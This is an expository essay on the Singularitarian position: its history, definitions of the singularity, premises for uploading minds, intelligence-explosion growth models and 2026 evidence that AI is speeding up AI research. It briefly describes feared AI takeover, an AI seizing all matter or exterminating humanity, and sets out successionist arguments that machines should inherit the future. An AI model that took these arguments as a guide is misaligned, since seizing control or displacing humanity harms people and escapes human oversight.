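# The Singulatarian Position on a Transition to Artificial Substrates

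## What Singulatarians believe and where the position came from

Singulatarians expect a technological singularity, a rapid and radical change in history caused by greater-than-human intelligence. They also expect minds or civilisation to move from biological brains to artificial hardware around the same time. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. A small movement, active mostly on mailing lists, then set out to hasten the event. Its best-known member founded a research institute that later turned to studying the dangers of AI.

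Most writers use the spelling "Singularitarian"; "Singulatarian" is Scott Aaronson's. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who is not a Singulatarian himself, described the position in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), a long essay on physics and free will. He wrote that Singulatarians look at trends in neuroscience, nanotechnology, AI and computing power and foresee a "phase transition" (the physicists' term for an abrupt change such as water freezing) perhaps 50 to 200 years away. He compared it to the first appearance of life on Earth, the appearance of humanity, and the inventions of agriculture and writing. On the Singulatarian account, the change begins when humans build AIs smarter than the smartest humans. Whatever goals those AIs have, they will notice that smarter AIs would serve those goals better, so they will build them, and the smarter AIs will do the same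 until the laws of physics prevent further improvement.

Aaronson reported only questions about the fate of humans. The AIs might wipe people out, or keep them as pets or as revered but less intelligent ancestors. They might invite people to upload their brains and live for billions of years in a simulated paradise. Or people might merge into a collective machine mind and stop being individuals. Singulatarians therefore make a forecast about machines, but their view of what will happen to humans is mostly hope. Many have acted on that hope by signing up for cryonics, the freezing of the brain after death so that some future intelligence might use the information in it to revive them.

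According to Aaronson, academics in the relevant fields mostly dismissed Singulatarians as nerds with hyperactive imaginations who had no idea how hard it is to model a brain. He granted that their timescales might be wildly off, but agreed with them in principle, up to a point, because they take the conventional scientific picture of the brain and follow it to its conclusion. If the brain is a "meat computer", anyone who thinks its program can never run elsewhere owes an explanation, and he wrote the essay partly to see whether one might be found in physics.

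### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Histories of the idea usually start with one sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) memorial to the mathematician, his friend of twenty-five years. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The term comes from mathematics, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value.

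Later writers have read more into the sentence than it says. Ulam was paraphrasing a conversation with von Neumann, and he did not record which of them used the word "singularity". He did not mention thinking machines. The sentence before it is about a different worry of von Neumann's, that humanity might one day lose interest in science.

The idea of thinking machines in the Singulatarian position comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first one before 2000, and that human survival depended on building it early. In his argument, humans build a machine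 that surpasses them, and the open question is whether it stays docile. He does not propose moving human minds into machines.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, first used "the Singularity" as a name in a short piece for *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling" at the subject. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the passage in its entry *Singularity*. Vinge compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. He was partly complaining as a novelist, because if minds greater than ours are on the way, writers can no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future.

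Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its standard form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to his idea, whereas von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress.

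The 1993 essay also contains the other half of the Singulatarian position. Vinge reported on a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation had held the previous August, where participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates. They disagreed about how close computers were to the power of a human brain. Some put the largest computers of 1992 within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. The best outcome Vinge could imagine for people was "that humans themselves would become their own successors". He expected a world in which minds copy and merge pieces of themselves, and he admitted that even the kindest version of it frightened him somewhat.

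Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, brought this idea to a mass readership and changed its emphasis. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, described the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He divided the history of the universe into six stages, each of which uses the information-processing methods of the one before: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of that intelligence through the cosmos. The singularity begins with the merger. Good described a machine overtaking humans, but Kurzweil expects humans to become the superior intelligence themselves, as technology becomes "indistinguishable from ourselves" and the nonbiological part of our intelligence grows vastly larger than the biological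 part.

### Who counts as one

Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. He belonged to the Extropians, a libertarian-minded circle of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The word did not catch on until Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist in the same scene, decided to build a movement. In a later account, quoted in a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky says he asked Plus for ownership of the word, got it, and defined it "to involve activism".

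The movement began as a mailing list. Yudkowsky's announcement *LIST* (1999) presented it as an offshoot of the Extropians' list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". He vetted every applicant, but wrote that he would relax the standard of dedication for millionaires who thought they might be interested, because the pool had plenty of brains and little money. The first subject the charter excluded was whether a future is desirable in principle, which people could still debate on the Extropians' list.

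A fuller statement followed on the first day of 2000. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he revised until April 2001, gave four principles as the definition and several more as a description of what adherents tended to think. The four are these:

- *Singularity.* A Singularitarian wants technology to create an intelligence greater than human. What that leads to is left open. One adherent might expect only enormous economic growth and an end to hunger, and another might expect computers made from the mass of the planet, with every human uploaded into a private paradise. Yudkowsky thought the two should make about the same practical choices.
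- *Activism.* Believing that the singularity will come is insufficient. A Singularitarian acts to make it more likely. Yudkowsky even graded the commitment: 25 per cent for helping when the chance arises, 50 for seeking out chances, 80 for planning and creating them.
- *Ultratechnology.* The singularity is a natural event with technological causes. "If you do something by pressing a button, it's technology", he wrote, and chanting a spell is magic. Greater intelligence therefore has to involve better hardware, since a new personal philosophy presses no buttons.
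- *Globalism.* The singularity has to be for everyone. A person who hopes to be the first upload and leave everybody else behind fails the test, and so does one who would count another group's success as a failure. An adherent may believe that the singularity will exterminate humanity, provided that he expects it to exterminate him too.

The first principle mentions uploading only as one possibility among several, so a person could be a Singularitarian by Yudkowsky's definition without expecting any human mind ever to be uploaded. Two other definitions are well known. Kurzweil applied the word to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it implies for their own life, without requiring them to do anything about it. Aaronson used it for people who look at the trends and foresee the singularity.

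Aaronson, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky define "Singulatarian" differently. Aaronson and Kurzweil would both include a woman who is sure that a singularity is coming, has thought hard about what it would do to her and her children, and dreads it. Yudkowsky would have turned her away from the mailing list. An enthusiast who funds AI research to speed things up, but has never thought about his own future, meets Yudkowsky's definition and not Kurzweil's. An argument against wanting the singularity therefore applies to Yudkowsky's group but does not apply to most of Aaronson's. Aaronson's wide sense is the useful one for examining whether the expectation is true. It was already in use by January 2013, when LessWrong's wiki entry *Singularitarianism* noted that some people apply the word loosely to anyone who predicts a singularity.

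Worley, one of the early activists, wrote in *Singularitarian FAQ* that all of them expected the singularity between the time of writing and about 2030. The most impatient predicted 2005 to 2010, but it did not happen then. Most agreed that if it had not arrived by 2030, some catastrophe had probably ruled it out. They hoped for general enlightenment, an end to pain, and life for as long as each person wanted it. Their worst fear was an end to all computation in the universe, and a more likely danger was an AI that seized all matter, including people, for its own purposes. Worley thought any AI built at the time would have a high chance of a bad outcome, but expected that chance to fall as research continued. He was writing for possible recruits and gave no counts, so his "all" and "most" are one insider's impressions of a small group.

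### Three meanings of "singularity"

"Singularity" is as hard to define as "Singulatarian." In a September 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had founded under another name, Yudkowsky sorted talk about singularities into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Accelerating change is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past misleads us about how much change to expect. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Over a century, ten doublings multiply the rate by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, which is why he expects the twenty-first century to bring roughly a thousand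 times the progress of the twentieth. If the rate doubled every twenty years instead, the factor would be 32.

The event horizon is Vinge's idea, named after the boundary around a black hole from which no information returns. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, so a future produced by better brains will differ in kind, not just in its gadgets. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. The argument is that you would have to play as well as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, to know where it would move. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, Vinge said he called it a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". But the chess example only shows that we can't predict the steps a better player will take, and we can still know something about the result. A weak player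 can't foresee Deep Blue's moves but can foresee quite reliably that it will win.

I. J. Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. It holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, just as each atom that splits in a critical mass of uranium causes more than one other to split. Intelligence then rises far above human level before physical limits stop it. The rise need not follow a smooth curve.

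Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another but the three strong claims do not. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 to predict what the world will be like. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, he is predicting the behaviour of minds beyond his own, which is impossible if the strong event horizon claim is true. He is also assuming that progress keeps its old pace after machines take over the research, which is false if the strong intelligence explosion claim is true.

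The writers do not fit neatly into these categories. In his 1993 essay, Vinge describes both the feedback loop and the barrier to predicting the future, and credits Good with having "captured the essence of the runaway". He says the old models fail, but then describes the world beyond that barrier in some detail, including the bandwidth at which its inhabitants would communicate. Still, people in the field felt they needed the distinction. Dvorsky, a transhumanist writer, complained that Kurzweil's fame had given him an unwarranted ownership of the term, and that Kurzweil used it to mean the steady acceleration of all technology, which was at odds with other scholars' usage.

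What the singularity implies for a move to artificial substrates depends largely on which meaning of the term is used. Accelerating change alone gives no reason for the move to happen at any particular time. An intelligence explosion does, since superhuman machines could do the neuroscience and engineering quickly. The event horizon, in its strongest form, counts against the position, because if nobody can know anything about life after the singularity, nobody can know that it would be good to be there.

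### What became of the movement

Yudkowsky and a few partners founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. At first it aimed to build a superintelligence quickly. The *Principles* argue that somebody will sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, that the superintelligence had better come first, and that any delay condemns people now alive to die of old age. This reasoning assumed that a vastly intelligent machine would also be a good one. Yudkowsky began to doubt that within eight months of the founding. In his April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he wrote that he had once been sure superintelligent meant super-ethical. He still thought this was probably true, but he now marked as unknown whether such ethics would look like kindness to humans. The institute turned to the problem of building a machine that would keep caring about people,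 which he called "Friendly AI".

Meanwhile Kurzweil was becoming the public face of the singularity. *The Singularity Wars*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a supporter of the institute, recounts the history. In 2006 the institute and Kurzweil launched the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference where well-known technologists talked about whatever interested them. Singularity University, with Kurzweil as its driving force, followed in 2008 and taught people to use new technologies for good causes. Yudkowsky called that kind of thing "technoyay". Kurzweil was also formally on the institute's board until 2010, although one commenter who had read the minutes concluded that Kurzweil did not know this for most of that time.

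*The Singularity Wars* recounts how the Singularity Institute and Singularity University, which had similar names but almost nothing else in common, avoided a fight over the name. The university bought the Singularity Summit and the whole "Singularity" brand, and in early 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A commenter was glad to see the Summit go because it had given stage time to people who did not really agree with the institute. The post's author had heard graduates of the university say they had been "at Singularity last week", took this as a sign that the word was finished, and suggested giving it up.

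People largely stopped using the label. Yudkowsky proposed, perhaps as a joke, that those who kept to the original activist meaning call themselves "Elder Singularitarians", as LessWrong's entry records. The ideas survived but developed separately. Good's loop is now a research topic under his own name for it, the "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for example, separates a loop that runs through AI software alone from loops that also need AI to improve chip design or chip production. None of that analysis depends on uploading, so researchers can work on it without forming a view on whether a mind could leave its brain.

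### What it would mean to move a mind

A substrate is the physical stuff a mind runs on. For humans it is neurons, and the proposed replacement is computer chips. Substrate independence is the claim that the same mind could run on different physical stuff if the right organisation were kept. The same chess program can run on two computers with quite different circuits, because its pattern of steps makes it that program. Substrate independence holds that minds are like the program in this respect, which is far from obvious.

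Uploading means moving a particular person's mind to a computer. The usual proposal is whole brain emulation, which means running a computer model that reproduces both a brain's outward behaviour and the way its parts act on one another. Building the model requires a brain scan fine enough to recover the connectome (the map of neurons and their connections) and whatever else affects how signals travel.

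Uploading requires an internal model of a particular person's brain. A program might pass the Turing test, conversing so well that a questioner could not tell it from a human, without being a model of anybody. Aaronson found this distinction implicit in two of Turing's remarks. In 1950 Turing argued that a digital machine could do well in such a test even though brains are not digital. In 1951 he conceded that the argument for a computer behaving like a brain assumes that calculation can predict the brain's behaviour, and that the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied this on quantum grounds. Aaronson observed that the two remarks are consistent if the first is about imitating some human or other and the second is about simulating one specific brain, though he knew of no place where Turing drew that distinction. A machine built from your grandmother's letters might talk convincingly like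 her, but nobody would say for that reason that she had been uploaded.

If uploading worked, the resulting model of a person would be data, which people can copy. Aaronson asked why one could not then run many copies of a person side by side, and what each copy would be.

Singulatarians also discuss a gradual route, in which a person adds or substitutes artificial parts until little or nothing biological remains. Kurzweil's merger is one example. Vinge thought that building up from existing humans, which he called intelligence amplification, might well be easier than building an AI from nothing. Gradual replacement avoids the single scan but still requires somebody to know what each part does. Aaronson asked how anyone would decide that a microchip was "functionally equivalent" to the neuron it replaced.

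### The position as five premises

Laid out as an argument, the Singulatarian position on moving to artificial substrates rests on five claims.

1. Machine intelligence feeds on itself. Machines that design better machines carry intelligence well past the human level, and they do it fast.
2. Minds are substrate independent.
3. People, or their machines, can read and copy a brain well enough to rebuild its organisation on other hardware.
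4. The copy is the same person. Whoever wakes up on the new hardware is the one whose brain went into the scanner, and not somebody new with the same memories.
5. The outcome is worth wanting.

No single founder argued for all five claims. Good's article is about the first. Vinge put forward the first, reported agreement on the second, and said he was unsure about the fifth. Kurzweil wrote as though all five were true.

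The premises matter differently to two groups who both welcome the end of biological dominance. The transfer view, that existing people should be moved to artificial substrates, requires all of the premises. If minds are not substrate independent, the new hardware runs only an imitation of a mind, which may not be conscious. If brains can't be scanned in enough detail, a mind could run on chips in principle but couldn't be transferred to them. If the copy is a different person, the procedure does nothing for the original, who may have died in the scanner. And if life afterwards is bad or empty, people have reason not to transfer even if the other premises hold.

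The feedback loop is the idea least closely tied to the transfer view, since ordinary neuroscience might learn to upload people over several centuries without any runaway in machine intelligence. The loop explains why the move should come around the singularity, when machines much cleverer than neuroscientists are available to work out how to do it. It also explains why anyone might feel pressed to go, since such machines would leave unaided humans behind. Without the loop, the transfer view is a respectable proposal about medical technology, but no longer a Singulatarian one.

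Successionism is the view that AI systems should inherit the future, even if no human mind is carried over. It requires the feedback loop, or some other way for machines to become worthy heirs, and the judgement that their future is worth wanting. It does not need the third and fourth premises, because nobody is being scanned and nobody has to survive. A successionist who values the successors for their knowledge or achievements does not need the second premise, substrate independence, either. One who thinks that a universe without experience would be worthless does need artificial hardware to be capable of supporting a conscious mind. This is still a weaker claim than the second premise as the transfer view uses it, which requires that the hardware can support *your* mind.

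The split is as old as the movement. One of the descriptive principles in Yudkowsky's document, "Apotheosis", holds out endless growth in mind and strength for every human being, which is the transfer view at its most hopeful. A few paragraphs later he considered the "Shiva-Singularity", in which everyone knows for certain that any superintelligence will exterminate humanity. He found this far less attractive, but thought all of humanity might still share it as a goal, since dying "in the creation of something better" seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age. This second argument doesn't depend on brain scanning or a theory of personal identity, only on the successor actually being better.

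## The feedback loop from machine intelligence to faster progress

The first premise rests on I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could start a series of ever better ones. Such a series need not explode. Suppose intelligence had a simple scale, and the first machine scored 10 per cent above the best human, the second scored 5 per cent above the first, and each later gain was half the one before. The series would never end, but no machine in it would score more than 22 per cent above the best human. Good explained why improvement might continue, but whether it explodes depends on how big each step is and how long it takes. Most of the later dispute is about those two quantities.

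### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. People will build AI within centuries.
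2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, it will take only decades more to reach AI++.
4. So AI++ will arrive within centuries.

Chalmers therefore allows for a much longer timeline than most Singulatarians do. He also makes every step conditional on there being no "defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops capable systems from using their capacities, such as a war or a decision by people or machines not to continue.

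He supported the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. He relied on an "extendible method" for the second premise, meaning a way of making intelligent systems that people can improve so that it makes more intelligent ones. Training a program is an extendible method if better training produces a better program, but having children is not. Brain emulation is a doubtful case because a better copying technique produces a more faithful copy rather than a more intelligent mind.

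The argument depends most on the third premise. Chalmers defended it with a "proportionality thesis", on which an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that is right, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can make a successor that is at least 10 per cent more intelligent again, so the gains can't shrink as they do in the series above. His evidence was that small differences in ability sometimes have enormous effects. Alan Turing, for example, was not vastly more intelligent than the average person, but he helped to invent the computer.

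Chalmers also described a "speed explosion", which requires only faster machines, not cleverer ones. Suppose machines need two years of their own working time to double the speed of the hardware they run on. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Fisher and Severini (2025) propose adding a "competition explosion" in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about AI's future. They trace the idea to Vinge's 1993 essay. Vinge thought superintelligence would be so valuable that people would do anything to build it first. If he was right, a collective decision to stop is a less likely defeater than it sounds.

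### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

Kurzweil based his forecast on the historical record. He accepted that every technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, growing exponentially for a while, and leveling off when it reaches its limits. Vacuum tubes, for example, shrank until they could shrink no further, and then engineers turned to transistors. Each technology helps people build the next, which starts a new and steeper S-curve. Fisher and Severini quote his phrase for the result, "a cascade of S-curves". Overall progress keeps growing exponentially even as individual technologies level off, a pattern Kurzweil named the law of accelerating returns. He traced it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and projected it forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s.

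The law holds only if another S-curve is ready each time the last one flattens. That has happened many times in computing, which is some reason to expect it to happen again, but the past pattern doesn't guarantee the next case. Fisher and Severini recall the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal extraction did not keep doubling at anything like that rate.

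Steady exponential growth isn't an explosion in Good's sense either. A quantity that doubles every two years forever becomes huge, but its growth never runs away, because that requires the doubling time to shrink.

### A simple growth model

A small model shows when they do. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling *A* doubles the useful work that a fixed set of computers can do. Let *R* be research effort. Then, with suitable units,

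d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−*b*</sup> *R*<sup>*l*</sup>

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent *l* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. At *l* = 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. Below 1, they make less than twice the progress because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At *b* = 0, a constant effort improves software by the same percentage every year. Above 0, that percentage falls as software gets better.

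Now let machines do the research. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as good supplies twice the research effort, so *R* is proportional to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* and dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *A*<sup>*l*−*b*</sup>. Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>*l*−*b*</sup> and divides the time to the next doubling by the same factor. If the first doubling takes a year, three cases look like this:

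| *l* − *b* | Each doubling, compared with the last | The tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | just as long | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long | 3.5 years | 20 years |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would take 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + …, or about 7.7 years. Physical limits would stop any real machine from improving before then. Chalmers's speed explosion is the extreme case in which *l* − *b* = 1 and each doubling takes half as long as the last.

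The top and bottom rows differ by only 0.4 in a quantity that nobody can measure well. But even in the bottom row, where the loop keeps weakening, software is 1,024 times better after twenty years. Machines could leave people far behind without an explosion, though it would take longer.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls it *r* and estimates it as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In the model above, *r* equals *l*/*b*, and an explosion requires *r* to be above 1. When human effort grows steadily, the growth rate of software settles at *r* times the growth rate of effort.

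In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of about 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Their best guess is above the threshold for an explosion, but a good part of the range is below it.

The historical data may also exaggerate *r*. Many algorithmic improvements help large AI models much more than small ones. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a new design that improves efficiency 1.1 times in a small training run and 4 times in one that uses 100,000 times as much computation. Companies have been enlarging their training runs, so some of the gain they credit to algorithms came from using more computing power. In a software explosion, computing power would stay roughly constant, and that part of the gain would disappear. Davidson thinks the bias is small, because companies probably compare new algorithms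 with ones only months old, and computing power grows little in that time. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

Another difficulty is that cleverer programs produce only part of the gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained language models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. They worked at a small scale, so the proportions could differ at the big companies. If the proportions are similar there, a machine that only invents better model designs would get the smaller share of the gain, and it would have to produce or select better data to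 get the rest.

The model also treats research effort, *R*, as a single quantity, although it is partly thinking and partly experiments, and AI experiments need computer chips. If machines supplied a million tireless researchers tomorrow, they would all have to share today's chips. How far thinking can replace experiments is an open question. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who studied four AI companies in 2025, got opposite answers from two versions of their analysis. In one, labour substitutes easily for computing power. In the other, which assumes that the experiments that matter are close to the size of the largest models, extra labour achieves very little without extra chips.

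### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are implausible. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average human. Sustained growth of that kind is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs unusually good evidence, and Thorstad finds none in Chalmers. The Turing example shows at most that some extra intelligence, close to the human level, once produced large gains, not that the same thing would happen repeatedly.

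He then turns to diminishing returns. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found that doubling chip density took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

The same figures are compatible with an explosion. Density doubled about twenty times over those four decades, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. The technology therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which corresponds to an *r* of about 5. The loop can still speed up when ideas get much harder to find, depending on how much harder they get for each unit of improvement. Thorstad would need to show that *r* falls below 1 for AI software.

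He answers that transistors are not intelligence. In chess, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady, linear gains in performance. This is a better objection, but much depends on the units. Every 400 points of advantage in chess ratings multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Nobody knows which of the two is the right scale for intelligence, so whether its growth is called linear or exponential depends partly on the scale chosen.

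Thorstad's remaining objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. When a process has several essential parts, the slowest one limits the speed of the whole. If machines did 90 per cent of AI research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times faster. Physical limits will eventually stop any growth. But a believer in the first premise can accept both points, since the premise requires only that the loop run until machines are well beyond humans. Ten times today's pace for a decade might be enough. Thorstad is right that nobody has demonstrated an explosion in advance, and his arguments count strongly against treating one as certain, but they don't show that *r* is below 1.

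### What companies measured in late 2026

Thorstad and Chalmers wrote before AI did a noticeable share of AI research. It does now, so there is finally something to measure.

The most detailed attempt to measure this feedback loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current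 acceleration. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through better software and bigger training runs. If each normally contributes half and only the software side speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total pace. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates very roughly ten times the labour, while Anthropic's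 own staff estimated about twelve.

Outsiders can check very few of these numbers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the conclusion but admits that it depends on the unreleased models, and that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate dropped from 1.9 to 1.4.

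The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist has proposed a different cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread opened in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company began using reinforcement learning to train them to reason step by step before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the earlier acceleration to the same time, though it found none on one of its four measures. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI doing research, because the models of 2024 weren't good enough. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit a year later. If so, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new slope, whereas if the feedback loop is responsible, it should keep getting steeper, but a single year of data is too little to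 tell which explanation is right.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what it would mean for the loop if METR is right. He breaks the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, and the second only slightly stronger. Progress doubled without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips, but chips could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. The third link looks a bit stronger. Davidson concludes that an explosion "could still go either way". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts sharply earlier. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting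 model had given less than 4 per cent to a speed-up as large as METR's figures imply.

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, its record of pretraining loss (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of such probabilities across every word or word fragment in the test text. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right answer a probability of one half would score 0.69.

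Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that a typical model assigns to the right answer rose by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and has risen by about 17 per cent a year in the second.

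The curve also has a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then released a model that, according to its president, combined the results of two years of research. The curve would bend sharply even if people had done all of that research themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test text was small and that the company may not have corrected for a 2024 change in how its models split text into fragments. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the earlier progress and make recent progress look faster by comparison.

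Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, while computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for research. This fits a feedback loop that is running but still depends on chips. Kaplan and Pachocki were both writing about how to limit the pace of progress. Pachocki proposed that companies stop at agreed levels of loss until they can monitor their models better,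 which in Chalmers's terms would be a deliberate defeater.

Google's evidence is mixed. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Parts of the work were becoming automatic, but people remained involved. The same month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had started on the self-improvement loop and researchers and models were building the next version together, according to *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. In late November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

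These statements conflict less than they seem to. "Recursive self-improvement" here means AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, and Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs by itself. AI can help with every part of the work while a slow step elsewhere limits overall progress. Faster releases are also weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can release four variants of one generation in five weeks without any of them being a major advance. The safety report deserves more weight than the other statement because Google set out to measure the speed-up there and had little commercial reason to understate it.

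There is much less doubt about what machines can do in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Machines can evidently do original intellectual work at the highest level, as Good's argument requires. But mathematicians need no laboratory and can check proofs on a computer, so these results support the first of Davidson's links and provide almost no evidence about the second, which concerns chips.

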